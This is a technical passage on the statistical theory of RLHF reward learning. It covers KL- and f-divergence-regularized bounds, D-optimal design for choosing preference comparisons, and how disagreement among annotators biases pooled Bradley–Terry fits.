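Wu and colleagues used β = 1 in their simulations, with six responses and five-dimensional features. The plug-in policy had slightly higher total loss than versions with an optimistic bonus, and its loss grew at a similar rate. This supports the theory for strong penalties but provides little evidence about β = 0.02. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factors are necessary.

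Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable if all the data come from the reference policy. Suppose β = 0.1 and one response has a reference probability of exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. This response has its own weight in the reward model, and its reward is either 0 or 1. Every other response has a reward of 0. If the rare response's reward is 1, the optimal policy uses it half the time, but only about one comparison in 11,000 includes it. Until one does, a method that assumes its reward is 0 risks losing 0.07, and a method that assumes 1 risks losing 0.43. D² is about 5,500 in this problem, so the two-stage algorithm also needs more data in its first stage because of the rare response.

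As in the earlier coverage bounds, the density ratio can overstate how much coverage linear rewards require, because the reference has to cover feature differences rather than individual responses. In the two-response example, the optimal policy is 1.76 times as likely as the reference to produce the better response. But the feature differences in its pairs vary less than those in the reference's pairs, so the covariance ratio C is only 0.42.

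The logistic function introduces a second exponential factor, which grows with the reward range rather than with 1/β. This factor appears as e^B in the sample sizes of Zhao and colleagues and corresponds to 1/γ in the earlier bounds.

Li and Yan show that a poor choice of queries can add exponential delays of both kinds. They analyse VPO, an optimistic method that gives a bonus to responses whose advantage over a fixed baseline policy is uncertain. One of their examples has three responses, with rewards 1, 0 and 0, and a uniform reference. If the first comparison leaves out the good response, VPO may keep favoring the two bad ones because their advantage over the baseline remains uncertain. It draws both responses from its current policy, so it compares the bad responses with each other, which gives no information about the good one. With probability at least 16%, the loss stays above 0.5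 for about the first exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the model allows. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Always drawing one of the two responses from the reference policy can also fail. If the reference nearly always gives a very bad response, the other response wins nearly every comparison, so the labels don't show which of the good responses is best. Li and Yan prove that an optimistic method of this type can then stay at a constant loss for up to exp(r_max)/2 rounds if the reference rarely produces a good response.

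Their own algorithm compares responses from two successive policies. For a finite set of responses without features, its total loss grows as T to the power (β+1)/(β+2) and depends only polynomially on the other parameters, which avoids the exponential factors. At β = 0.02 the exponent is 0.505, so the average loss per round falls roughly as 1/√T, which is slower than the fast rate.

### Penalties other than KL

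The fast rate does not depend on the KL divergence in particular. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, replace it with an average of f(w), where w = π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) is the density ratio and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(w) = w log w gives the usual penalty. If the derivative f′ has an inverse h, the optimum is

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) h( (r*(s,a) − λ(s))/β ),

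where λ(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The results also require that f′ is undefined at w = 0. The plain chi-squared penalty fails this requirement because its slope at zero is finite, so the best policy may drop some responses entirely. Total variation fails because its slope takes only two values and has no inverse.

The first algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward, and compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Its total loss over T rounds is of order

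(1/β) · C_f · d_E · log(NT/δ),

where C_f is the largest value of h′/h over the responses and the rewards in the model class (and mixtures of those rewards). Working out h′/h from the formulas for f gives the following values at density ratio w.

| Penalty | f(w) | h′/h |
|---|---|---|
| KL, as in standard RLHF | w log w | 1 |
| KL plus chi-squared | w log w + (w − 1)² | 1/(1 + 2w) |
| Jensen–Shannon | w log w − (w + 1) log((w + 1)/2) | 1 + w |
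| Forward KL | −log w | w |

For the standard penalty the factor is 1, so this optimistic method has no exp(1/β) in its bound. For forward KL the factor is the density ratio, which can be very large. Suppose one response has reward 1 and a reference probability of 0.1%, all others have reward 0, and β = 0.5. The optimum under forward KL makes that response about 500 times as likely as under the reference policy, whereas the standard penalty would make it at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. All four penalties give a logarithmic total loss, but under forward KL it may take more than a small number of rounds to benefit from it.

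Computing the bonus requires an optimization in every round. A second algorithm avoids this by using the derivative of the optimal policy to decide where to sample, and its final policy has a loss of order 1/T.

### Can the total loss stay bounded?

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, claims stronger bounds than a logarithmic rate. In online training, the total loss stays below a constant regardless of the number of rounds. With fixed data from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially in n. Both results use "temperature-zero regret", the reward lost by a greedy policy that always takes the response with the highest estimated reward, rather than loss under the KL-regularized objective. The algorithm still samples from the penalized policy to collect its data.

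The exponential rate is plausible for a fixed problem in which the best response leads by a clear margin. The greedy policy errs only if the estimate is off by more than that margin, and the probability of this falls exponentially in n. Minimax bounds such as Theorem 3.10 give 1/√n because they allow the margin to shrink as n grows.

Kang's theorem assumes that the best response leads all others by at least the same fixed amount under every reward in the fitted class, not just the true one. This rules out the usual linear model. If the permitted parameters form a ball, one can move continuously from any parameter to any other, and the best response can change along the way only through a tie, which the assumption forbids. Every permitted parameter must therefore give the same best response to almost every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn about the greedy policy. The theorem is useful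 only for classes with separate parts, such as a finite list of candidate rewards.

The simulation used a linear reward with 25 weights between 0 and 1. Kang acknowledges that this class violates the assumption, since setting all weights to zero gives every response the same reward. Kang selected a true reward under which the best response leads by at least 0.27 for every prompt. For β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the total loss leveled off after about 100 of 200 rounds. This fits the argument for a fixed problem with a clear margin. The bound would be enormous at small β, because for pairwise comparisons it contains a factor of exp(8B/β), where B now limits the size of the rewards.

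### When the goal is the unregularized optimum

All the KL-regularized results compare the learned policy with π_β, which deliberately gives some probability to worse responses. Suppose the real goal is the highest reward, and the penalty is only a tool for learning. Let π* be the policy that always picks the best response, and let

K = E_s[ log( 1/π_ref(π*(s)|s) ) ],

which is its KL divergence from the reference. If the best response always has a reference probability of 1%, then K = log 100 ≈ 4.6.

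Since π_β maximizes J, we have J(π_β) ≥ J(π*), and J(π*) is the best possible reward minus βK. The learned policy's reward is at least J(π̂), because the penalty is never negative. Its loss in reward is therefore at most

βK + Cd/(βn),

using the large-sample bound for near-even choices. The first term is the bias from the penalty and the second comes from estimation. Lowering β reduces the bias but makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the reward. The sum is smallest at β = √(Cd/(Kn)), where it equals

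2√(KCd/n).

This is the 1/√n rate again. With 50 features, 100,000 comparisons, C = 1 and K = 4.6, the best β is about 0.010, which gives a bound of 0.096, half from each term. At β = 0.1, the estimation term is 0.005, but the bias term is 0.46. Four times as many comparisons would halve both the best β and the bound.

The bias can be far smaller than βK for a particular problem. With two responses, a uniform reference and a reward gap of 1, the bias at β = 0.1 is 0.00005, because the penalized policy picks the better response almost every time. The bias is of order β when competing responses have rewards within about β of the best, and a worst-case guarantee has to cover this case.

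The calculation also assumes that C stays bounded as β falls. If the only available guarantee has a factor of exp(2/β), as in Wu and colleagues' result for fixed data, the estimation term would grow without bound if β shrank like 1/√n. β would have to stay above about 2/log n, which is 0.14 for a million comparisons. The bound on the loss in reward then falls only as 1/log n, far more slowly than the pessimistic policy's 1/√n.

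## Which comparisons should annotators be asked to make?

A D-optimal design divides n labels among the candidate pairs so that, when choices are close to 50/50, no estimated reward difference in the pool has a large-sample standard error above √(4d/n), where d is the number of features. No other division guarantees a lower maximum. A developer can compute the design before anyone labels a pair. In simulations with up to 100 features, D-optimal designs needed 30% to 60% as many labels as the closest alternatives to perform equally well. In a test with 3,072 language-model features and human ratings, they did not clearly beat random selection.

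### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

Start with a pool of candidate pairs, each with a feature difference x, and let π(x) be the share of the labels that goes to each pair. The data covariance is then

Σ_D = Σ_x π(x) x xᵀ.

For near-even choices, the variance of the estimated reward difference for a pair z is 4/n times zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z, the square of its coverage coefficient. To make the worst variance in the pool as small as possible, the developer has to minimize

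g(π) = max_x xᵀΣ_D⁻¹x.

A D-optimal design instead maximizes the determinant of Σ_D, which minimizes the volume of the confidence ellipsoid around the estimate. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that if the pool spans all d dimensions, an allocation maximizes the determinant exactly when it minimizes g, and the minimum of g is d.

The proof uses the derivative of log det Σ_D with respect to π(x), which is xᵀΣ_D⁻¹x. The average of these derivatives, weighted by π, is tr(Σ_D⁻¹Σ_D) = d for every allocation, so the largest is never below d. Shifting a small share of all labels to one pair x changes the log-determinant at the rate xᵀΣ_D⁻¹x − d. If π maximizes the determinant, this rate cannot be positive for any x, so no squared coefficient exceeds d. Conversely, if no squared coefficient exceeds d, no shift increases the log-determinant, and since the log-determinant is concave, π maximizes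 it.

There is a D-optimal design that uses at most d(d+1)/2 distinct pairs, however large the pool, because a symmetric d × d matrix has only that many free entries.

### An example with three responses

Suppose one prompt has three responses, A, B and C, each with its own reward. Only reward differences matter, so we can set the reward of C to zero, which leaves d = 2 unknown weights, the rewards of A and B. The feature differences are (1, −1) for A–B, (0, 1) for B–C and (1, 0) for A–C.

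Suppose that the developer splits 400 labels evenly between A–B and B–C, or spreads them evenly over all three pairs.

| Pair | Squared coefficient, two pairs labelled | Standard error | Squared coefficient, three pairs labelled | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.14 |
| B–C | 2 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.14 |
| A–C | 4 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.14 |

Spreading the labels across all three pairs lowers the worst standard error from 0.20 to 0.14 without raising the other two. A–B loses a third of its direct labels, but the A–C and B–C comparisons now provide indirect evidence about it. Every squared coefficient equals d, so the design is optimal by the theorem. Reaching the same worst standard error with only two of the pairs would take 800 labels.

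### What the design guarantees

The estimation bound limits the data-norm error, and the design limits the factor by which that error can grow on any one pair. Lemma 3.1 and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality together give, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every pair in the pool at once,

|x·(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ √d · C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) ).

The worst reward error is therefore of order d/(γ√n). If the pool contains every pair of responses to each prompt, a greedy policy that chooses among those responses loses at most this much on any prompt. Pessimism is then unnecessary, because no response in the pool has poor coverage.

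With 50 features, 100,000 labels, L = B = 1, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, the bound is 1.55, while reward differences are at most 2. The large-sample standard error for near-even choices is only 0.045. A normal approximation with a multiplier of 4.6 covers all pairs in a pool of 10,000 at once, with a worst error of about 0.20. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) partly closes this gap. Its finite-sample bound on the squared estimation error has one factor of 1/γ instead of two, but adds a logarithm in n.

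*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) analyses a D-optimal design for choosing pairs from a fixed pool. It bounds the greedy policy's loss on its worst prompt. If features and parameters have length at most 1 and there are at least d² labels, this loss is at most of order d/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. For the example with 50 features, the paper's explicit bound is about 14. The largest possible loss is 2, and the bound falls below that only at nearly 8 million labels. Part of the excess comes from using a bandit confidence set. Because the pairs are fixed in advance, Lemma 3.1 could be used instead, without the logarithm.

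They also prove that no way of choosing pairs has a better rate in the worst case. For d ≥ 16 and n ≥ d², there is a problem in which any method loses at least

e⁻⁵ d/(4√n).

This is 0.0003 for the same example, so the two bounds agree on the rate but allow a wide range for the size of the loss. The construction also gives a prompt 2^d responses, one at each corner of a d-dimensional cube. With a pool of M pairs, the order improves to √(d log M/n).

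The guarantee requires the whole pool to be available before labelling. It can fail if prompts arrive one at a time and the developer must choose a pair for each as it arrives. Scheid and colleagues give a sequence in which every prompt except the last involves only the first feature, and the last involves only the second. A single label cannot determine the sign of the second feature's weight, so the loss on the last prompt stays above a constant however many labels came before.

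### From a pool of pairs to a fitted reward

A developer can carry out the design in six steps.

1. Sample several responses to each prompt and list the pairs within each prompt.
2. Compute the features and the difference x for each pair.
3. Find the allocation π with the largest determinant.
4. Multiply π(x) by n and round up to a whole number of labels.
5. Collect the labels.
6. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood.

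The Frank–Wolfe algorithm handles the third step. It starts from any allocation that spans the space, finds the pair with the largest squared coefficient m, and shifts a share

(m − d)/(d(m − 1))

of all labels to that pair, which is the share that increases the determinant most. It repeats this until m is close to d. In the three-response example, start with the labels split between A–B and B–C. A–C has m = 4, so a third of the labels move to it, and the design is optimal after one step.

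A greedy method adds one label at a time instead and needs no rounding. Because

det(V + x xᵀ) = det(V) · (1 + xᵀV⁻¹x),

the label that increases the determinant most goes to the pair whose reward difference is currently most uncertain.

Computing the design is manageable with few features. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) reports that a general-purpose convex solver took 5 seconds for 100 prompts and 50 seconds for 800. Rounding to whole numbers of labels can become the larger problem, because it can add as many as one label for each pair in the design. That is at most 1,275 extra labels for 50 features, but could be as many as 8.4 million for 4,096.

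A design may also ask for many labels on the same few pairs. This is efficient if the reward is linear, but can hide nonlinearity if it isn't. In the earlier example, the only feature f is length in hundreds of words and the true reward is 4f − f². If the pool contains responses of up to 400 words, the D-optimal design compares only 400-word responses with empty ones. Both have a reward of zero, so annotators split evenly and the fitted weight tends to zero. The labels fit a linear reward perfectly, although a 200-word response has a reward of 4. Random pairs would also lead to a poor linear fit, but their labels would reveal that the reward isn't linear.

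The choice of pool matters for a similar reason. The design can assign many labels to responses with extreme features, such as gibberish, because their rewards are hard to estimate. If the policy will never produce such responses, the developer should remove them before computing the design.

### When random selection fails and when it is enough

Random selection does badly when a few pairs carry information that the others lack. Mukherjee and colleagues give an example with L questions and two answers to each. One answer has the same features for every question. The other has one feature for the first L − 1 questions and a different feature for the last. With L = 100 and 400 labels, random selection gives the last question about four labels, so the standard error of its reward difference is about 1.0. A D-optimal design gives the last question half the labels, so its reward difference and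 the one shared by the other 99 questions each have a standard error of 0.14.

The same example shows why random selection has no guarantee that depends only on n and d. Suppose the pool contains as many questions as there are labels. Random selection then has about a 37% chance of never picking the last question, in which case the developer can only guess which of its answers is better. For at least one of the two possible rankings, that guess is wrong at least half the time, so the expected loss on that question is at least 18% of the reward gap. More labels do not help if the pool grows with them.

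A developer can calculate in advance a limit on how much a better allocation of labels could reduce the variance. Let m be the largest squared coefficient when every pair in the pool gets the same share of labels. The worst variance is then proportional to m, and no design can reduce it below the same multiple of d, so it can fall by at most a factor of m/d. The same limit applies to the average variance over the pool. If the features are rescaled so that the pool's covariance is the identity, every x has a squared length of at most m. The eigenvalues of Σ_D therefore sum to at most m under any allocation, and their reciprocals sum to at least d²/m. The average variance is proportional to this sum of reciprocals, which equals d when the shares are equal.

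If the feature differences are Gaussian and the pool contains a million pairs, m/d is about 2.3 for 50 features but only 1.1 for 4,096. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian vectors have about the same length after rescaling, so no pairs are especially informative. Real hidden states may contain more unusual directions, which would raise the ratio. These figures assume near-even choices and enough labels for a random sample to resemble the pool.

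### Why the best design depends on the unknown reward

Some labels are more informative than others, which the design so far has not taken into account. The Fisher information of a comparison with feature difference x is σ′(θ*·x) x xᵀ, and the slope σ′ is small when one response nearly always wins. Maximizing the determinant of Σ_D favours large feature differences, which often have large reward gaps and therefore predictable labels.

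Suppose the reward has one feature with a true weight of 1, and the pool's feature differences range from 0 to 6. The unweighted design puts every label on the difference of 6, where each label has information 36 × 0.0025 = 0.09. The best choice is a difference of about 2.4, where annotators prefer the better response 92% of the time and each label has information 0.44, about five times as much. If no difference in the pool exceeded 2.4, the unweighted design would be optimal.

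Ignoring the slopes increases the worst large-sample variance by a factor of at most 1/(4γ), because this variance is at most d/(γn) under the unweighted design and at least 4d/n under any design. This bound is 2.4 for reward gaps up to 2, but 101 for gaps up to 6.

The true slopes depend on θ*, which the developer doesn't know. One option is to ignore the slopes, as Scheid and colleagues do. A plug-in design uses some labels to make a first estimate of θ*, then allocates the rest using the slopes computed from that estimate. An adaptive design updates the estimate and the allocation after every label or batch.

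Mukherjee and colleagues compared unweighted and plug-in designs on an artificial problem with 36 features and 500 labels. The table gives averages over 100 runs. The error is the largest squared error in a reward difference, and the last column is the share of pairs that the fitted reward put in the wrong order.

| Design | Largest squared error | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 15.8 | 10.7% |
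| Plug-in after 100 labels | 100.4 | 14.2% |
| Plug-in after 200 labels | 65.8 | 11.4% |
| Plug-in after 300 labels | 30.5 | 10.3% |
| Plug-in after 400 labels | 19.8 | 10.4% |
| True slopes | 9.2 | 9.2% |

Knowing the true slopes would have reduced the largest error by 42%. But slopes estimated from 100 or 200 labels were so inaccurate that using them was worse than ignoring them. Waiting for 300 labels gave about the same ordering accuracy as the unweighted design, but the largest error was higher.

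Liu and colleagues choose comparisons adaptively in their work on dual active learning. Their algorithm picks the pair that most increases the determinant of the estimated Fisher information, collects a label, refits the reward and repeats. They prove that the estimate's covariance approaches that of the D-optimal design for the true slopes, which an unweighted design does not achieve in general. The result is asymptotic, so it gives no sample size at which adapting starts to help.

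In their simulation, with five features and 1,000 labels chosen from 10,000 candidate pairs, adapting did help. When annotators were assigned at random, the generalized variance (the determinant of the estimate's covariance) was 11 times larger for the unweighted design than for the adaptive one, and about 4,600 times larger for random selection. The determinant multiplies the variances in five directions, so these ratios correspond to variances 1.6 and 5.4 times larger in a typical direction. The average distance from the true weights also fell, from 3.30 with random selection to 1.84 with the unweighted design and 1.48 with the adaptive one. However, all three averages exceed 1.12, the length of the true weight vector, so an estimate of all zeros would have been closer on average.

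### Choosing which prompts to rank

The theorem extends to rankings. Mukherjee and colleagues consider L prompts with K responses each and ask which prompts annotators should rank. They replace the vector x with a matrix A_i, whose columns are the feature differences of all pairs under prompt i. The D-optimal allocation over prompts then satisfies

max_i tr(A_iᵀ V⁻¹ A_i) = d, with V = Σ_i π(i) A_i A_iᵀ.

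Their algorithm, Dope, samples prompts according to this allocation and fits the full Plackett–Luce likelihood. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared errors summed over the pairs under any one prompt are at most of order

K⁶ (d² + d log(1/δ))/n.

The factor K⁶ is 4,096 for rankings of four, and most of it comes from the loose K⁴ in Zhu and colleagues' bound for the full likelihood. When the rewards are equal, the earlier large-sample calculation gives a mean squared error per pair of at most 2d/((K − H_K)n) for the worst prompt. That limit is 4d/n for pairs and about 1.04d/n for rankings of four, so longer rankings reduce the error.

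A second theorem bounds the expected number of pairs in the wrong order. A pair with reward gap Δ contributes at most

exp( −Δ²n/(C K⁴ d) + d ).

This falls below 1 only when n exceeds C K⁴d²/Δ². With pairs (K = 2), 36 features, a gap of 0.5 and C = 1, n must exceed about 83,000 labels, far more than in any of the paper's experiments.

Dope needed far fewer rankings than the closest alternatives to reach the same ordering accuracy. The table lists the number for each method.

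| Data | Responses per prompt | Features | Closest alternatives | Dope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 4 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar, a set of questions with several model answers | 5 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic's assistant dialogues | 2 | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

Uniform random selection was among the closest alternatives on the artificial and Anthropic data. Mukherjee and colleagues note that it is often competitive when features already cover the space evenly. For the two real datasets, they reduced text embeddings from 768 dimensions to 10 or 6 and multiplied each question's entries by each answer's. They then fitted a linear reward to the original preferences and used it to simulate new rankings. These experiments measure how efficiently each method recovers a linear reward. They do not test whether the design also helps when people's preferences are not linear in the features.

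Dope takes the K responses under each prompt as given. If a prompt has 100 responses, there are 3.9 million ways to choose four of them, too many for an ordinary design calculation across many prompts. M-AUPO, the algorithm by Lee, Yi and Oh, avoids listing all the combinations by building each set one response at a time.

### Choosing the next query from earlier answers

Active Preference Optimization (APO), by Das and colleagues, chooses pairs one at a time. Mukherjee and colleagues describe it as greedily reducing the largest error among the candidate pairs. Das and colleagues analysed a version with plug-in slopes but ran their experiments with an unweighted one. According to Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, APO's bound is smaller than their own by a factor of √d, which bounds the policy's loss after n labels at order d/√(γn), up to logarithms. This bound depends on d and n in the same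 way as the bound for a fixed design, and depends less strongly on γ than the bound from Lemma 3.1.

Scheid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to wait for each label before choosing the next pair. They suggest labelling pairs in batches and revising the selection strategy between batches.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues study a harder version of the problem, where annotators compare whole trajectories, such as a robot's movements. A developer cannot simply request a trajectory with given features, but has to find a policy that produces it. Searching over policies for the most informative pair is computationally intractable, so their method uses random rewards to explore:

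1. Draw a reward parameter from a normal distribution around the current estimate, with more spread in the directions that the labels cover poorly.
2. Train a policy on this reward and record one trajectory from it and one from a reference policy trained on the latest estimate.
3. Repeat without collecting labels until the determinant of the information matrix, counting the unlabelled pairs, has grown by a fixed factor.
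4. Use the greedy method to choose which of these pairs to label, and stop once the determinant reaches the value it would have if annotators had labelled every pair once.
5. Refit the reward and begin the next batch.

Over T rounds, the total loss is at most of order √(d³T/γ), up to logarithms, and the number of batches grows only as d log T, so annotators can work on many pairs in parallel. A simpler version, which only explores and requests a label in every round, returns a policy with a loss of order √(d³/(γT)). The extra factor of √d compared with APO comes from random exploration.

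The stopping rule in step 4 saves labels only if some pairs are more informative than others, which the theory doesn't guarantee. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of labels proportional to T to keep the total loss at order √T. The rule also compares determinants, and two datasets with the same determinant can have very different worst errors. For example, a covariance with eigenvalues 4 and ¼ has the same determinant as one with eigenvalues 1 and 1, but its worst direction has four times the variance.

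The experiment's task was to balance a pole on a simulated cart, and preferences were generated from the task's built-in reward. Over ten runs, all versions of the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. The version with D-optimal selection performed best and used far fewer labels. The task is simple and the labels came from a known reward, so the result may not carry over to people's judgments of text.

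### Do the gains persist with language-model features?

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test, using 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot responses. Their fixed features were the 3,072-dimensional hidden states of Gemma-7b-it. Each method chose 5,000 comparisons from the training portion, in batches of 50 or 100. The table covers the methods that choose which pairs to compare but assign annotators at random. The score is the average human rating of the response that the fitted reward ranked highest among the two to four available. Accuracy is the unweighted average over nine benchmark categories of chat and coding comparisons.

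| Selection method | Score, batches of 50 | Score, batches of 100 | Accuracy, batches of 50 | Accuracy, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.7 | 69.3 | 62.7% | 64.4% |
| Unweighted D-optimal | 68.8 | 68.7 | 63.3% | 65.1% |
| Adaptive D-optimal | 68.4 | 68.4 | 63.7% | 61.6% |
| APO | 66.2 | 66.1 | 58.2% | 58.6% |

Batch size does not affect random selection, so its two results, which differed by 0.6 points in score and 1.7 points in accuracy, should differ only by chance. The unweighted design's advantage in accuracy was smaller than this 1.7-point difference, and its scores were level with those of random selection or slightly lower. The adaptive design had the lower score in both settings, and APO was clearly worse than random selection on every measure. Only the full method, which also chooses which annotator to ask, scored higher than random selection in both settings,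 at about 69.7.

Several explanations are plausible. With 5,000 labels for 3,072 features, any estimate of the slopes is poor, and plug-in designs also failed in the 36-feature simulation when the estimates were poor. The batch version also selects the highest-scoring pairs all at once, so many of them may provide the same information. A linear reward on these features is only an approximation, and it may fit worst on the pairs with the most extreme features. Even without these problems, the calculation for Gaussian features suggests there may be little to gain with thousands of dimensions.

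## What happens to the bounds when annotators disagree?

The error bounds so far assume that all annotators share one reward. If they don't, a single model fitted to their pooled labels still converges, but its limit can rank two responses in the opposite order from the annotators' average reward. More labels reduce the sampling error but not this bias. Fitting a separate reward for each annotator avoids the bias but takes far more labels. It takes fewer if the annotators' rewards depend on a few common directions in feature space, though each annotator still has to supply a fair number.

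### Same reward, different noise

Annotators who want the same thing can still disagree because some choose less carefully than others. We can model this by giving each annotator a consistency b ≥ 0 and setting the probability that they choose the first response to σ(b θ*·x). An annotator with b = 0 picks at random. Liu and colleagues distinguish three cases in their work on dual active learning. b can be the same for everyone, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, it can vary by annotator, or it can vary by both annotator and topic, so that one person can be reliable on economics but careless about music.

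If a developer knows b, little changes. The model is still a logistic regression, with bx in place of x, and the earlier bounds apply to the rescaled differences. The Fisher information of a label becomes

b² σ′(b θ*·x) x xᵀ.

For a reward gap of 1, the factor in front of x xᵀ is 0.42 at b = 2 and 0.0099 at b = 0.2, so one label from the more consistent annotator gives as much information as about 42 labels from the less consistent one. More consistency isn't always better, since the factor falls to 0.089 at b = 6, where the labels are so predictable that each one adds little information.

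Ignoring differences in b distorts the estimated reward. For a single pair, it changes only the size of the estimated gap, since every annotator is more likely than not to choose the better response. Across several features, it can also change the ranking. Suppose the true weights on accuracy and style are both 1, but annotators judge accuracy with b = 2 on one topic and style with b = 0.5 on another. A fit that ignores b converges to weights of 2 and 0.5. If a response is one unit better in accuracy and two units worse in style than its rival, its true reward is lower by 1, but the fitted model scores it higher by 1.

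Estimating b from the labels requires a convention for scale, because doubling every b and halving θ leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues treat b as known in their theory and suggest estimating it from past preference data. But comparisons alone can't distinguish a careless annotator from one with weak preferences.

### Choosing both the question and the annotator

Dual active learning uses differences in consistency to get more information from each label. Let V be the information collected so far. Asking an annotator with consistency b about a pair x multiplies the determinant of V by

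1 + b² σ′(b θ̂·x) xᵀV⁻¹x,

so the algorithm chooses the pair and the annotator for which this factor is largest. This extends the D-optimal design of the previous sections from pairs to combinations of pairs and people. A difficult question can go to a highly consistent annotator, while an easy question may be more informative if a less consistent annotator answers it.

Also choosing the annotators beat random selection in the earlier test on chatbot ratings, but the guarantee covers the error in one shared reward. Suppose that reward is already well estimated and a new annotator has exactly the opposite preferences. Since b can't be negative, the best fit for this annotator is b = 0. The algorithm would treat their answers as pure noise and stop asking them for labels. This could remove a minority with different values from the dataset, and the remaining labels would agree better with the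 model.

### What a pooled fit converges to

Now let annotator j have a reward parameter θ_j. If a random annotator labels each pair, the pooled probability of choosing the first response is the average

p(x) = E_j[σ(θ_j·x)].

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pooled probabilities to the model's probabilities. Each pair counts in proportion to how often annotators compare it. For a linear reward, the minimizer θ̄, called the "pseudo-true" parameter, satisfies

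Σ_i ( p(x_i) − σ(θ̄·x_i) ) x_i = 0

when the limit on its length has no effect. If everyone shares one reward, θ̄ is θ*. Otherwise it generally differs from the average of the θ_j, because the model matches average probabilities and the logistic function is not a straight line.

Suppose that 80% of annotators have a reward gap of −0.5 between two responses and 20% have a gap of +3. The average gap is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the first response has the higher average reward. The two groups choose it with probabilities of 37.8% and 95.3%, which gives a pooled probability of

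0.8 × 0.3775 + 0.2 × 0.9526 = 0.4925.

The fitted gap is log(0.4925/0.5075) = −0.03, which reverses the order. The minority's preference is six times as strong as the majority's, but the labels don't reflect much of that strength because a choice probability can't exceed 1.

The result also depends on which pairs the developer selects. In the next table, the reward has one feature, which the majority weights at −0.5 and the minority at +3. All comparisons have the same feature difference.

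| Feature difference | Pooled chance of choosing the first response | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 51.1% | +0.17 |
| 0.5 | 51.4% | +0.11 |
| 1 | 49.3% | −0.03 |
| 2 | 41.5% | −0.17 |

When feature differences are small, the logistic function is nearly straight and the fitted weight is close to the average of +0.2. As the differences grow, the fit moves towards a majority vote. A design that favors large feature differences, as an unweighted D-optimal design often does, would therefore change what the model estimates as well as how precisely.

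No single reward can reproduce all four rows, even though each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues give the condition for a Bradley–Terry model to fit exactly, which implies that the log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons. For three responses A, B and C whose features fall in steps of 1, the pooled log-odds are −0.03 for A against B and −0.03 for B against C. They should therefore be −0.06 for A against C, but they are −0.34.

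Lemma 3.1 still holds in a limited form, with θ̄ in place of θ*. The proof still works because the labels vary independently around their pooled probabilities and the systematic errors can't shift the best fit. The confidence set therefore shrinks around θ̄ at the usual rate, and pessimism doesn't correct the bias, as is also true when the true reward is nonlinear.

### The cost of keeping annotators apart

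Suppose that 1,000 annotators label 50 pairs each, and that the reward model uses the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B. Separate rewards have 4,096 weights per annotator, or about 4.1 million in total, for 50,000 labels. A shared representation assumes instead that

θ_j = Uα_j,

where U is a 4,096 × k matrix common to all annotators and α_j contains k personal weights. The columns of U are directions in feature space that people care about to different degrees, such as accuracy or formality. With k = 10, the model has 40,960 shared parameters and 10,000 personal ones.

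| Approach | Parameters | Parameters per label |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 4,096,000 | 82 |
| Shared representation, k = 10 | 50,960 | 1.02 |
| One pooled reward | 4,096 | 0.08 |

Separate fitting is hopeless here, since 50 linearly independent feature differences always lead to the separation problem described in the first section.

Sharing reduces the ratio by a factor of 80, but a ratio near 1 is still high. For near-even choices, the large-sample squared error in the data norm, averaged over annotators, is four times the number of parameters per label. With N annotators and m labels each, this is

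4k/m + 4dk/(Nm).

In the example, the two terms are 0.8 and 3.3, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 2.0. This figure is rough because the formula assumes many more labels than parameters. Recruiting more annotators reduces only the second term. Even with unlimited annotators, the error would not fall below 0.89, because each person's ten weights are estimated from that person's 50 labels. Lowering the error to 0.5 takes at least 160 labels from each annotator.

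The pooled fit has a sampling error of only 0.57. By the same formula, it is more accurate for the average annotator unless individual reward gaps differ from the pooled ones by more than about 1.9 in root mean square. Pooling can therefore be sensible when annotators disagree mildly and each provide few labels, even though it is biased.

### Why recovery needs diverse annotators

The shared directions can be learned only if enough annotators care about each one. Suppose k = 2 and each annotator provides 50 labels. If 999 annotators judge responses by accuracy alone and one judges by style alone, the first direction is estimated from 49,950 labels and the second from 50, so pooling information across annotators doesn't improve the estimate of the second. If half the annotators cared about each, both directions would have 25,000 labels.

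*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states this as a condition on the k × N matrix of personal weights. Its smallest squared singular value must be at least of order N/k. With personal weights of length 1, the squared singular values sum to N, so the condition requires them to be spread roughly evenly over the k directions. In the example with one dissenter, the smallest squared singular value is 1, while with an even split it is 500. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar assumption and notes that not every pair of parties has to differ, as long as the whole collection spans the space.

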